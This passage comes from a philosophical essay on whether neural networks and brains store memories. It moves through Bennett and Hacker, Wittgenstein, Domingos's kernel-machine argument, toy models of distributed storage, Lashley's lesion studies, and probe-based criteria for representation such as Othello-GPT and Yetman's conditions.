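Bennett and Hacker also object to saying that the brain remembers. In their view, people remember, and it makes no sense to say that a part of a person does. They call this mistake the "mereological fallacy", after mereology, the study of parts and wholes. The philosopher Anthony Kenny had earlier called it the "homunculus fallacy". If we say that the brain understands or remembers, we have to ask how a collection of neurons could do so, and we may end up imagining a little person inside it.

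Glock thinks both names are wrong. A fallacy is a bad argument, and "Mary's brain remembers" is a single statement. The objection can't rest on a general rule about parts either, because Mary's hand can hurt. Glock recasts it as the charge of a category mistake, and accepts that charge. A category mistake is applying a concept to something that is not even a candidate for it. But Glock thinks it goes too far to deny that the brain is the organ with which people think.

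Levy rejects even the revised charge in his reply to Michael Pardo and Dennis Patterson, who use Bennett and Hacker's argument against some uses of brain evidence in court. They imagine a defendant whose brain activity supposedly shows knowledge of a crime, but who can do nothing that would count as showing it. They ask on what basis anyone could claim that the defendant has this knowledge.

Levy answers that we use our ordinary criteria for memory to identify what we are talking about, but they don't settle what it is. People first identified water as the stuff in rivers and lakes, and chemists later found that it was H₂O. After that, the chemical test was at least as good a way to decide what was water as the everyday description. Similarly, research on memory might give us good reason to say that someone who sincerely denies knowing about an event still has a memory of it. We already accept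 that people can remember a word they can't produce at the moment, when it is on the tip of their tongue.

Levy is right that a brain state can sometimes be better evidence than behaviour. The mice that froze only when light reactivated their labelled cells otherwise behaved as if they had forgotten the shock. But researchers could interpret the cells' activity only because it made the mice behave as if they remembered, so Pardo and Patterson are right that behaviour has to be part of the evidence.

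For networks, Bennett and Hacker's objection mainly affects how researchers should talk. It may be a category mistake to say that layer 17 knows where the Space Needle is, but researchers can still report that changing the layer's weights makes the model answer that it is in Rome. None of the six claims requires a layer to know anything. Bennett and Hacker would also deny that a computer knows things, but a system needs only to do something reliably to have a capability.

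The objection does contain a useful warning, which Wittgenstein illustrated with music. Suppose that hearing *God Save the King* changes an area of the brain, and that destroying this area prevents the person from remembering the occasion. Wittgenstein says this gives us no reason to think that the area represents *God Save the King* better than *Rule, Britannia!* He is right about that experiment. As with Mary and the boat, even claim 3 needs a narrower contrast, in which the damage leaves the person's memory of *Rule, Britannia!* intact. That result would still leave open whether the area represents the tune.

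### A trace that needs a reader

The neuropsychologist Gianfranco Dalla Barba rejects traces for a different reason, which Moyal-Sharrock presents as a development of Wittgenstein's view. He argues that a trace exists in the present, and nothing about a present object makes it a memory of the past. A yellowed photograph, for example, suggests an earlier time only to someone who knows how photographs age. So something else must connect the trace with the past event. Something must also select the right trace and reject false ones, since people do not count a false memory as remembering.

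Defenders of traces usually say that all this happens unconsciously. Dalla Barba argues that this gives an unconscious process the abilities of a conscious person, who can judge that something happened and reject what did not, and so explains remembering by an inner reader who can already remember. Wittgenstein made the related point that even if memory showed us scenes as vividly as a hallucination, we would still have to remember in order to know that they were past.

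The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that this kind of objection works best against an older theory, in which a soul inspects an image and infers what happened. Most modern defenders of traces do not think people are aware of their traces. They think a trace helps cause a person's awareness of the past event.

This reply leaves open how the right trace gets chosen, but choosing need not take any intelligence. A program can find the closest match to a photograph by subtracting numbers and adding up the differences, and none of those steps is itself remembering. A player piano plays whatever tune is punched into its paper roll, with nobody inside who can read music. An explanation that puts a reader in the head is circular only if the reader needs the same ability we are trying to explain, so it can avoid circularity by using steps simpler than remembering.

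Dalla Barba argues that a computer can attach a date to each record, but "1962" marks something as past only for someone who has the idea of time passing. I think he is right that no mark on a trace could do this by itself. So remembering an event takes more than having a trace of it, but there may still be traces. His point also does not apply to much of what networks do, since answering "Seattle" or recognising a face requires no thought about the past.

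### Recognising without comparing

In notes he dictated in the 1930s, Wittgenstein denied that we usually recognise people by comparing them with a stored picture, as the police might identify a suspect from a photograph. When someone you know comes into the room, you may simply say "Hello!" A picture of how they looked ten years ago may come to mind, but often only after you have recognised them.

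One of his examples is a man who has seen a sample of cloth and goes to a shelf to fetch a bolt of the same colour. He may picture the sample and compare each bolt with that image. He may have no image, but feel a tension that relaxes when he reaches the fifth bolt. Or he may look at five bolts and take the fifth, with nothing else going on in his mind. We are inclined to say that in the last case he did not really recognise the colour, because he had nothing to recognise it by.

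Wittgenstein replies that the image does not solve that problem. If the man needs something to recognise the cloth by, he also needs something to show him that the cloth matches the image. That would take a picture of matching, and then something to show him that this picture applies. At some point he has to respond correctly without consulting anything further. Wittgenstein adds that if training can make an image come up automatically when someone hears a word, it could also make the person do the right thing without the image.

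Wittgenstein's descriptions of what people notice do not rule out that the man unconsciously compares the bolts with an image. But his argument about training doesn't depend on what people notice, and it shows that recognition doesn't require a comparison. A lock, for example, opens only for its own key, yet it contains no picture of the key. A locksmith could work out the key's shape by taking the lock apart, so the lock carries information about the key, but turning the key doesn't involve looking that information up.

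### Three programs

Computers can recognise things with or without stored examples. Take the examples 1→2, 2→4 and 3→6 again.

A nearest-neighbour program stores the examples. Given a new input, it measures the distance to each stored input and gives the answer that goes with the closest. For the input 5 the closest is 3, so it answers 6. If we delete the example 3→6, it answers 4. A nearest-neighbour program for recognising faces would work much as the police do with their photographs. Such programs have a separate record for each example, which we can point to and remove.

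Training sets the weight of the one-weight model from earlier to 2. We can then throw the training examples away. Given the input 5, the model multiplies it by 2 and answers 10, without comparing 5 to any stored example.

Image classifiers are much larger versions of this model, and the contrast is less clear in them. The last layer of a face classifier usually has a list of weights for each person. The program multiplies each list by the activations from the layer before, adds up the products and picks the person with the highest total. We could reasonably call each list a template and the multiplication a comparison, although training shapes the template using all the photographs, including those of other people, and it is not a copy of any of them. *Rejecting Cognitivism* (Beckmann, Köstner and Hipólito, 2023) makes the related point that nobody can recover the exact image from the activations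 alone, though engineers often save them as a summary of it. Many face-recognition systems combine the two methods. A trained network turns each photograph into a list of numbers, and the system compares that list with the ones it has kept for known people.

The third program is a language model with access to a file. When asked where the Space Needle is, it searches the file, finds a line that gives its location as Seattle, and answers from that line. This is storage in Bennett and Hacker's sense, because someone wrote the fact in the file. If we change "Seattle" to "Portland" in the file, the model will probably answer "Portland", although its weights have not changed.

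The model also has to be able to search the file and understand what it finds. We could write instructions for this in a second file, but the model would need to be able to use that file too. Eventually it has to do something without looking up how. Wittgenstein makes the same point about tables and the rules for reading them. This seems to me the best argument for taking retained abilities to be more basic than stored records. A system can have abilities without any records, as the one-weight model does, but it needs abilities to use records.

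### Domingos and the training examples

In 2020 the computer scientist Pedro Domingos argued that trained networks are closer to the nearest-neighbour program than they look. His paper was called *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*. Gradient descent is the standard training method, in which each small change to the weights goes in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. A kernel machine keeps its training examples and answers by comparing a new input with them:

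$$y(x) = b + \sum_i a_i\, K(x, x_i)$$

Here $K$ measures how similar the new input $x$ is to the training input $x_i$, $a_i$ is the importance of that example, and $b$ is a constant. A kernel machine adds up contributions from many examples, whereas the nearest-neighbour program uses only the closest one.

Domingos's argument starts from the fact that each step of training is a sum of pushes on the weights, one from each example. A push that improves the answer to $x_i$ will also change the answer to $x$, and it will change it a lot if the two answers depend on the same weights in the same way. Let $\nabla f(x)$ be the list of numbers that says how much the output for $x$ would change if we changed each weight slightly. We can then measure the overlap by multiplying the lists for $x$ and $x_i$ entry by entry and adding up the products. If the steps are very small, adding up the pushes over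 the whole of training gives

$$f_{\text{end}}(x) = f_{\text{start}}(x) + \sum_i \int e_i(t)\; \nabla f(x)\cdot\nabla f(x_i)\; dt$$

where $e_i(t)$ says how strongly, and in which direction, the remaining error on example $i$ pushes its output at time $t$. The trained network's answer is therefore its answer before training plus a contribution from every example, and the contribution is larger for examples that the network treats as similar to the new input. Domingos concluded that the weights are in effect the training examples laid on top of one another.

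For instance, if the one-weight model starts with a weight of 0 and we train it on the squared error, the three examples contribute 5/7, 20/7 and 45/7 to its answer for the input 5, which add up to 10. So the model gives exactly the answer we would get by comparing 5 with all three examples, although it seemed to compare 5 with nothing. If it is really making that comparison, Wittgenstein was wrong about recognition, at least in networks.

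There are several objections to this conclusion. The equation is exact only for infinitely small steps, and real training takes larger ones, which is why Domingos says "approximately". A more serious difference is that an ordinary kernel machine gives each example a fixed importance, while Domingos acknowledged that in his version the importance can change with the new input. His measure of similarity also comes from the network itself and usually changes as the network learns, so it cannot replace an account of what the network has learned. We would still need to know how the network came to treat two photographs as similar.

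The main objection here is that the equation describes how the network came to give its answer, not what it does when it answers. Calculating the contributions requires the training examples and a record of how the weights changed during training, and the finished network contains neither. Suppose we train a second one-weight model on the single example 1→2. Its weight also ends up at 2 and it answers 10 for the input 5, but the whole contribution comes from that one example. The two finished models are identical and do the same multiplication, so they cannot be comparing 5 with three examples in one case and with one in the other.

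Like Wittgenstein's seeds, the two models contain nothing that reveals their different histories, but they behave identically, whereas his seeds grew into different plants. Domingos's argument therefore does not refute Wittgenstein's more modest suggestion, which allows that a network can recognise something without a separate copy of an earlier example to consult. In larger networks, different training usually leaves different weights, from which people may be able to work out something about the examples, as the locksmith can work out the shape of the key.

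## Many memories in the same weights

The three examples in the one-weight model all followed one rule, so a single weight could fit them all. Storing two unrelated memories takes at least two weights, and a two-weight model is enough to show how a network can store a memory that none of its weights stores alone.

Each input is now a pair of numbers. The model multiplies each number by its own weight and adds the products. Training has to make it answer 1 to the input $a = (0.6, 0.8)$ and 2 to the input $b = (0.8, -0.6)$. We can store both memories by multiplying each input by its answer and adding the results:

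$$w = 1\cdot a + 2\cdot b = (0.6,\ 0.8) + (1.6,\ -1.2) = (2.2,\ -0.4)$$

These weights give 2.2 × 0.6 − 0.4 × 0.8 = 1 for $a$ and 2.2 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 2 for $b$. Learning has left a lasting change that produces the answers, which is all that claims 1 and 2 require.

Suppose we look for the memory of $a$ in one of the weights. Setting the first weight to zero changes the answers to −0.32 and 0.24. Setting the second to zero changes them to 1.32 and 1.76. Each change makes both answers wrong, so neither weight belongs to just one memory, which makes this a minimal example of distributed storage.

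Yet we can remove one memory without affecting the other. Subtracting $1\cdot a$ from the weights leaves (1.6, −1.2), which gives 0 for $a$ and still gives 2 for $b$. This works because $a$ and $b$ are perpendicular, so changing the weights along $a$ doesn't change the answer to $b$. If we plot the two weights as a point on a plane, the memories lie along two perpendicular lines that are tilted relative to the weight axes. Claim 5, that a memory occupies a delimited place, is true if a direction can be a place, but false if a place has to be a weight or a set of weights.

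This model's arithmetic gives no reason to prefer either choice, because rotating the inputs and the weights by the same angle leaves every answer unchanged. In larger networks, individual neurons do have a special status, because each applies a fixed function to its own sum.

The direction of a memory depends on what else the model remembers. If we replace $b$ with the input $c = (1, 0)$, which must also give 2, the adding rule fails because $c$ overlaps with $a$. The weights that work are now (2, −0.25). To remove the memory of $a$ without disturbing $c$, we have to change only the second weight, from −0.25 to −1.5. The memory of $a$ used to lie along $a$ itself, but now it lies along the second axis. Anyone who wants to isolate one memory in a large network therefore needs an estimate that takes the other inputs into account.

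### Crowded weights

Two weights cannot store a third independent memory. The input $c$ equals $0.6a + 0.8b$, so if the model gives 1 for $a$ and 2 for $b$, its answer to $c$ must be 0.6 + 1.6 = 2.2. Larger networks can store far more memories, partly because their answers don't have to be exact. A language model completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" correctly as long as "Seattle" scores higher than every other word.

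Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026), in *Factual recall in linear associative memories*, calculated how much room this creates. Their network is a single square table of weights with $d$ rows and $d$ columns. It turns each input, a list of $d$ numbers, into a score for every possible output, and it has stored an association, such as a city with its country, if the right output scores highest. For random inputs and outputs and large $d$, the greatest number of associations $p$ that it can store satisfies

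$$\frac{p \log p}{d^2} = \frac{1}{2}$$

With $d = 1000$ the table has a million weights, and the formula gives a capacity of about 46,500 associations, or one for every 21 or 22 weights. At most 1,000 lists of 1,000 numbers can all be perpendicular, so most of these inputs must overlap. The adding rule still works for fewer associations. The best weights store more because they raise each correct score only just above its strongest competitor, so each association's share depends on all the others.

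Activations can be crowded in the same way. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) uses the term "superposition" for a layer of $n$ dimensions that represents many more than $n$ features, each as a direction. This is possible because the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, a mathematical result cited in *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026). Features that are only almost perpendicular interfere slightly with one another, and the paper uses this interference to explain why networks forget old tasks when they learn new ones.

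A single brain cell can also serve several memories. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) points out that a neuron reported to respond to pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston also responded to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*. People had taken the neuron as evidence that one cell could stand for one person.

### Lashley's rats

The psychologist Karl Lashley spent 33 years looking for memory traces in the brain. He trained rats to run a maze, destroyed parts of their cortex (the brain's outer layer) and tested how well they still ran it. According to Harvard University's *Karl Lashley*, his failure to find a localised trace led him to the principle of mass action, that the loss depends on how much of the brain is damaged. He also proposed equipotentiality, which he defined, as quoted in W. W. Norton's *Memory and the Equipotentiality Debate*, as the apparent capacity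 of any intact part to take over the functions of a destroyed one. In 1950 he wrote that his experiments had shown a good deal about "what and where the memory trace is not" (quoted in New World Encyclopedia's *Karl Lashley*).

Distributed storage predicts mass action. Suppose a model has 100 weights and stores one memory, in which every input number is either 0.1 or −0.1 and the right answer is 1. The adding rule makes each weight equal to its input number, so each contributes 0.01 to the answer. If we destroy 30 weights, the answer falls to 0.7, whichever 30 we choose.

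However, several separate memories could produce the same result. Intropsych's *how are memories stored* explains that a maze offers a rat many cues. A rat that can no longer use one kind can still follow smells or the feeling of its legs running in a certain direction. If the memories for each kind of cue were stored in a different part of the cortex, larger injuries would remove more of them, and the rat would get gradually worse even though every memory had a location.

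A surgical cut also resembles setting a weight to zero, in that it removes whatever is in one region. Mice lost their fear of a tone when researchers killed selected, scattered neurons, which shows that a memory can depend on particular cells without having a region to itself. Lashley could not have detected this kind of dependence with surgical cuts.

*Fifty years since Lashley's In search of the Engram* (2001) summarises Lashley's 1950 conclusion as the view that memories are distributed within functional areas of the cortex, so he did not think they were spread evenly over all of it. Language models show a similar pattern at a coarse scale. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, traced the neurons that models use in 46 tasks involving language, formal reasoning, social reasoning or physical reasoning. The neurons overlapped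 for tasks that draw on the same brain network in people and were distinct for tasks that draw on different networks. This roughly locates whole kinds of task, but it doesn't show whether single facts have a location.

### Whether common sense needs separate beliefs

Distributed storage also seems to threaten our ordinary explanations of what people do. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, start from the common-sense view of beliefs and memories. On this view, we can gain or lose beliefs and memories one at a time, as when Henry wakes from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. A belief also has a content, and it produces other beliefs and actions because of that content.

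Their main example is Inspector Clouseau, who hears the butler say he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train no longer runs. He infers that the butler is lying. According to common sense, he relied on his belief about the hotel, his belief about the train, or both.

Ramsey and colleagues then built a small network with 16 input units, four middle units and one output. They trained it on 16 statements to give an output above 0.9 for true ones, such as "Dogs have fur", and below 0.1 for false ones, such as "Fish have legs". It also answered correctly about "Cats have legs", which was not in the training set. Every answer depended on many weights, and each weight affected the answers to many statements. Ramsey and colleagues concluded that it makes no sense to ask whether the memory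 that dogs have fur played a part in a particular answer. They also trained a second network on the same statements plus "Fish have eggs". Its weights differed from the first network's in many places, and they could not identify any part of it as the extra memory.

If human memory works like this, they argue, the word "belief" refers to nothing in people, and beliefs will turn out to be like phlogiston, a substance that chemists once invoked to explain burning but that does not exist. They defend only this conditional and think it too early to say whether human memory works this way. In terms of the six claims, they argue that if claim 3 is false, explanations that cite a particular belief are undermined. The same reasoning would apply to "the model says Seattle because it remembers that the Space Needle is there", since nothing in the model would be that memory.

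Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, replies that something can be a cause without being a discrete part at the level below. Geneticists treat the sickle-cell gene as a distinct cause of a disease, although its chemical structure may have no distinct role in the laws of biochemistry. Egan thinks the common-sense view of beliefs is about what they do and leaves open how brains or networks realise them. She also cites a simple network by Malcolm Forster and Eric Saidel that lets one add or delete a single distributed representation. Ramsey disputed the example, arguing that the network's discrete features were not truly distributed.

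The two-weight model supports Egan and also answers the more specific point about Clouseau. When the input is $a$, the two weights contribute 1.32 and −0.32 to the answer. The share $1\cdot a$ contributes 1 and the share $2\cdot b$ contributes 0, so the memory of $a$ produced this answer and the memory of $b$ contributed nothing, even though each weight stores part of both. The question that Ramsey and colleagues called senseless therefore has a definite answer, at least for some networks with distributed storage.

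The philosopher Andy Clark proposed a different test, on which a belief caused an action if the person would not have acted without it. Stich objects in *Do True Believers Exist?* that Clouseau might have reached his conclusion from his belief about the train alone, even though without that belief he would have thought of the hotel and reached the same conclusion. Suppose $a$ stands for the train, $b$ for the hotel, and any answer above 0.5 for "the butler is lying". If Clouseau thinks of both, the input is $a + b$ and the answer is 3. Removing the train's share leaves 2 and removing the hotel's leaves 1, so by Clark's test neither belief caused the conclusion. The shares give a better account, in which the train contributed 1 and the hotel contributed 2. If Clouseau thinks only of the train, the hotel contributes nothing, even if he would have thought of it without the train.

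An answer can be divided neatly this way only when the model simply adds contributions together, and networks with many layers do more than add. The shares can also depend on how the weights are divided.

Ramsey and colleagues anticipated that their networks might contain separate codes that nobody had noticed. They admitted that finding such codes would seriously undermine their argument, but left it to critics to show that this was likely. Kwon and colleagues came close to finding them when they subtracted one class's share from an image classifier and left the other classes intact, though being able to recognise a class, such as cats, is different from having a belief about it. Methods for finding feature directions in language models offer further candidates, but *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, has a section on their documented failures.

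Directions also avoid an objection that Ramsey and colleagues raised to treating activation patterns as beliefs. A person can believe for years that kangaroos are marsupials, but an activation pattern lasts only while the network processes an input. The activation along a direction is just as brief, but the weights that produce and respond to it remain.

Stich later stopped arguing that beliefs do not exist if our theory of them is mistaken. Astronomers before Copernicus were badly wrong about the planets, but the planets still existed. Stich came to think that no correct theory of reference settles whether a word from a seriously mistaken theory still refers to something. So even if networks contained nothing as separate as common sense takes beliefs to be, we could say either that they have no beliefs or that beliefs are less separate than we thought.

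### Traces with less and less in them

Philosophers who think that remembering requires traces have had to decide how much of their earlier account still applies if storage is distributed. Martin and Deutscher's trace resembled the groove of a gramophone record. Michaelian and Sant'Anna's *Memory without content?* describes how Sutton and Bernecker replaced it with changes in the strengths of many connections, each of which serves many memories. Bernecker still asked how such traces store content, as though each memory remained a separate item.

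Sarah Robins argued in 2016 that this combination does not work. The causal theory needs a trace to connect a recollection to one particular past event, and distributed traces do not record which event contributed what. We can see the difficulty by training the two-weight model on one example instead of two, the input (2.2, −0.4) with the answer 5. If both weights start at zero, ordinary training ends at (2.2, −0.4). The model then outputs 1 for $a$ and 2 for $b$, although it was trained on neither. Its weights are the same as those of the model trained on both, so we cannot tell from the weights alone whether there were two past events or one.

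One response is to deny that traces have content. Daniel Hutto and Anco Peeters, whom Michaelian and Sant'Anna discuss, hold that remembering a skill, a fact or an event never involves retrieving stored content. They borrow De Brigard's description of a trace as a disposition of certain brain regions to reactivate, given the right cue, in roughly the pattern they had during the experience. On this view, "encoding" means acquiring the disposition, "retrieval" means exercising it, and "storage" is only a name for the time in between. Hutto adds that children's thoughts come to represent particular past events only after the age of three, when children start to tell stories about the past with their parents.

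Few people would object to this account of skills, but it is more surprising for facts and events, where recall produces something that can be true or false. One could object that a disposition to produce a certain content already carries that content. Michaelian and Sant'Anna suggest the reply that a disposition is not the sort of thing that can store anything, and Bennett and Hacker make the same point about abilities. Whatever we call the trace, it must still carry the information that a witness reports without outside help.

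Michaelian goes further in his simulation theory. He holds that to remember an event is to imagine it, with the same system people use to imagine the future. Since future events don't cause our thoughts of them, he sees no reason to require that past events cause our memories of them. In 2016 he also argued that there is no way to determine how much of a recollection must come from the original experience, so perhaps none of it has to.

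### A network with minimal traces

Markus Werning's trace minimalism is a compromise between these positions. It holds that remembering requires a trace linking it to the experience, but that the trace is sparse and represents nothing, and general knowledge fills in the rest. In *From Minimal Traces to Scenarios of the Past*, Righetti, Fayyaz and colleagues (2025) built a network to show that this could work.

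The network takes an image of a handwritten two-digit number and compresses it into a list of codes from a fixed set. A random mask then deletes some of the codes, and the surviving codes are the trace. At recall, a transformer predicts the missing codes from the surviving ones, and a decoder turns the completed list back into an image. The training images showed only numbers divisible by three, so the transformer could learn both what digits look like and which digits go together. The researchers left 00, 36 and 72 out of training to test whether the transformer had learned the rule.

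The researchers used a separate classifier to judge whether an image still showed the right digit, and set the standard at 80% correct. Without the transformer, the traces met this standard only if the mask deleted no more than 25% of the codes. With it, they met the standard with up to 62% deleted, provided the number was divisible by three. The traces alone scored about 33 percentage points lower at that level of deletion. For both digits together the standard was 64%, which is 80% of 80%, and the network reached it with 63% of the codes deleted. The researchers estimated from compressed file sizes that the trace at this point held 3.16% as much information as the image. The transformer scored about 19 points lower on numbers that broke the rule, but did well on the three numbers it had never seen.

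Righetti and colleagues count a state as a representation only if it sorts things into categories, combines with other states to form more complex ones, and depends reliably on what it represents. They conclude that the completed memory is a representation but the trace is not, because the classifier cannot reliably sort the trace. The conclusion about the trace depends on the 80% standard. A 45% standard, which is still well above the 10% expected from guessing, would have counted the same traces as representing a digit.

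Even if the trace is thin, it must also carry information about the particular number. There are 34 two-digit numbers divisible by three, counting 00. If all are equally likely, a system that names the right one 64% of the time must have at least 2.3 of the 5.1 bits needed to identify it with certainty. The transformer's general knowledge is the same for every image, so these bits can come only from the trace.

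The best argument against doing without traces altogether is that, with every code deleted, the network could only guess among the 34 numbers and would be right about 3% of the time. Righetti and colleagues present their critical point as an answer to Michaelian, since it sets a minimum on what must come from the experience. That minimum varies with the standard, the material and what the system already knows, but it is above zero for details that general knowledge cannot supply. Michaelian could reply that those details might come from a photograph or a friend instead, in which case the disagreement is about what to call remembering.

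The network is not a test of distributed storage, though, because it keeps a separate trace for each image and retrieves that trace at recall. Its traces are thin but not shared, so Robins's difficulty does not arise for them.

### Which event a thin trace picks out

A thin trace can still explain why a system recalls one thing rather than another. The network recalls a 36 rather than a 72 because different codes survived the mask, and changing those codes would change what it recalls. In the two-weight model, the shares $1\cdot a$ and $2\cdot b$ explain recall in the same way, although they occupy the same two weights.

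It is harder to explain why a recollection is of one past event rather than another. Righetti and colleagues compared the recalled images with the originals and found that different examples of the same digit had become more alike. Two people's handwritten 36s might look almost the same after recall, so the recalled image is a poor guide to which of them the network was shown. In this network the separate traces identify the original, because each came from one image. With shared weights, there may be nothing that identifies it. Suppose the two-weight model learns the answer to $a$ on Monday and is trained on the same example again on Tuesday. Its answer already has no error, so Tuesday's training changes nothing, but a model that missed Monday's training would have learned the same weights on Tuesday.

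It hardly matters which sentence a model learned the Space Needle's city from, but the source of a memory does matter when a witness who has seen two boats capsize recalls one of them. To recall that one, the witness must have kept some detail that differs between the two events, such as a red bow, and a distributed trace can carry that detail. If nothing in the witness's present state distinguishes the two events, only the witness's history can determine which one the witness is remembering.

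## When an internal state counts as a representation

A trace can carry information about a past event without representing it, which is what Righetti and colleagues concluded about the surviving codes in their network. Claim 4 requires a representation, which the system must also use because of the information it carries. People who work on neural networks often use the word more loosely, for any list of activations between input and output. William Ramsey, who had trained a small network with Stich and Garon, complained in 2017 that essentially anything on the causal path through a network is now called a representation. The representational theory of mind explains thinking by inner states that stand for things. Ramsey thought it was turning into a "causally relevant to the processing theory of mind", which is empty. On this loose usage, claim 4 follows from claim 2 without an experiment.

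### Four conditions and three criteria

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, takes up Ramsey's complaint and proposes a more demanding standard. An internal state R of a system S represents a feature z if it meets four conditions:

- Information: R carries information about z.
- Exploitability: S can use that information, so that its behaviour towards z can depend on R in a way that fits what R is about.
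- Behaviour: using the information enables S to behave robustly towards z, which means that small changes in the circumstances do not upset the behaviour.
- Role: R plays a causal part in the mechanism that produces this behaviour.

The information condition uses a standard measure, mutual information:

$$I(X,Y) = H(X) - H(X|Y)$$

$H(X)$ is the average surprise in learning the value of $X$, and $H(X|Y)$ is the average surprise that remains once $Y$ is known. Suppose a translation program receives English and French sentences equally often, so that the language of a sentence has an $H$ of 1 bit. If some state inside the program always differs between the two languages, knowing the state leaves no surprise, so the state carries 1 bit about the language. If the state allows a correct guess only 90% of the time for each language, about 0.47 bits of surprise remain after the guess, so the state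 carries at least 0.53 bits.

Yetman requires only that the amount of information be greater than zero, which is very easy to satisfy. For example, a map of Toronto carries information about the ink available at the factory that printed it. The map represents the streets and not the ink supply because people use it to find their way around the streets and don't use its information about the ink. Whether an internal state counts as a representation therefore depends mostly on the other conditions.

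In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding proposes three criteria for representation. A pattern of activations must carry information about a property, the system must use that information to perform a task, and it must be possible in principle for the activations to misrepresent the property. Harding and Yetman both draw on the philosopher Nicholas Shea, who thinks many representational explanations work by identifying internal states that stand in usable relations to the world and interact to perform a task.

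Harding includes misrepresentation as a criterion because researchers want to explain a model's failures as well as its successes. Suppose a model wrongly judges the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, and someone suggests that it took "waltzes" for a verb. This suggestion makes sense only if the model has a state that can be wrong about which words are verbs. Yetman replies that accuracy alone explains neither success nor failure. A map that shows only Toronto's highways correctly will serve a driver who stays on them, and someone who holds a perfect map upside down will get lost. Yetman is right about that, but Harding's criterion still marks an important difference between representations and other effects. A guitarist's calluses are not representations by this criterion because, although they result from practice, they cannot be mistaken about how much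 the guitarist practised.

The two accounts also differ in scope. For Harding, whether a state counts as a representation depends on the task, so a state might represent the Space Needle's city when the task is completing one kind of sentence. Yetman thinks a representation should help to explain behaviour wherever the feature matters, as a map of a city helps with any journey across it. Yetman's account fits better with the idea of a capability, which has to persist when the wording changes.

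### A fact that the network never uses

Researchers often use a probe to look for information in a network. A probe is a small separate program that they train to predict some property from the network's activations. Belinkov (2021) explains in *Probing Classifiers* that training a probe can be seen as estimating mutual information, and that the result depends on the probe and its training data as well as on the network.

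A probe can detect information that a network doesn't represent, as in a tiny model whose input is two numbers, each 0 or 1. The first indicates whether a question is about the Space Needle, and the second whether it is in English. The middle layer copies both numbers, and the output adds them with a weight of 1 on the building and 0 on the language. A probe on the middle layer identifies the language every time, but changing the language number never changes the answer, because the model multiplies that number by zero.

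By Harding's criteria, the layer carries information about the language but fails the test of use. By Yetman's, it fails the role condition. Whether the information is exploitable is less clear. Yetman recommends small probes, reasoning that if a simple program can extract the information, the much more complex network can too. The probe here is very simple, but the model would need different weights to use the information the probe finds. A successful small probe therefore shows that a network of this kind could learn to use the information, but it doesn't show that this network can already use it.

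Neither account strictly implies that the middle layer fails to represent the language. Yetman offers the four conditions as jointly sufficient and takes no position on whether they are necessary, and Harding calls the criteria building blocks for a theory. To reach that conclusion, we have to include use in the definition of a representation, as claim 4 does. There is a good reason to require use. If unused information counted, a list of the moves in a board game would represent the position on the board, since anyone who knows the rules can work out the position from the moves.

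Li and colleagues (2023) trained a language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. They then trained probes to classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty from the model's activations, with an error rate of 1.7%. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein raise the possibility that the activations contained only the moves, and that the probes may have learned the rules of Othello themselves.

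Researchers can test whether a model uses an internal state as a representation by changing the state and checking whether the output changes accordingly. In a model trained to predict Othello moves, Nanda and colleagues (2023) found a direction in the activations for whether a square belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. When they changed the activations along that direction to switch a square's owner, the model's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. A negative result would have been less informative, because the model may not use the state, or another state may be enough to produce the same output.

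Even a state that the network uses may represent something other than what researchers think it does. Levinstein and Herrmann (2024) trained probes on a language model's activations to separate true statements from false ones. The probes' accuracy fell sharply on negated versions of the same statements, in some cases to below chance. The probes had found something that correlated with truth in the training statements but not in the negated ones. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, a forum post on the philosophy of interpretability, raises the same issue for a vision model, which might represent dogs or only fluffy-looking things.

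Othello-GPT is good evidence that networks contain representations, but these are in its activations, and claim 4 is about the lasting change that training leaves in the weights. Nanda and colleagues altered the model's representation of the board in the current game, not a memory of a game in the training data. The model retained from training a way of working out boards, and a system can retain that without storing a record of any board.

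We can also apply Yetman's conditions to weights. The one-weight model's weight is 2 because its training examples doubled the input. If they had tripled it, the weight would have been 3, so the weight carries information about the ratio in the training examples. For any input, the model's answer depends on the weight in the appropriate way, and the weight helps to cause it. The weight therefore represents the ratio by these conditions. Claim 4 is true of this model, although claim 3 is not.

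### The steam engine's governor

If a single multiplication can involve a representation, the conditions may be too easy to meet. The philosopher Tim van Gelder's best-known example, from 1995, strengthens this worry. It is James Watt's governor, which keeps a steam engine at a steady speed when the load changes. The engine turns a vertical spindle with two hinged arms, each with a heavy ball at the end. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards, and a linkage partly closes the steam valve. When it slows down, the arms drop and the valve opens.

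An engineer could do the same job with a device that measures the speed, compares it with the desired speed, calculates a correction and then adjusts the valve. That device would need something inside it to stand for the speed. Van Gelder argued that Watt's governor contains no such thing. The angle of its arms, $\theta$, obeys the equation

$$\frac{d^2\theta}{dt^2} = (n\omega)^2\cos\theta\,\sin\theta - \frac{g}{l}\sin\theta - r\,\frac{d\theta}{dt}$$

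where $\omega$ is the engine's speed, $n$ the gearing, $g$ gravity, $l$ the length of the arms and $r$ the friction at the hinge. At a constant speed the arms settle where $\cos\theta = g/(l\,n^2\omega^2)$. Arms 20 cm long hang at 45° when the spindle turns about 80 times a minute, and at 60° when it turns about 95 times. Anyone could then read the speed from the angle. But while the speed is changing, the angle lags behind it, and the angle is itself changing the speed through the valve. Van Gelder thought that "representation" was too simple a word for two quantities that continually shape each other.

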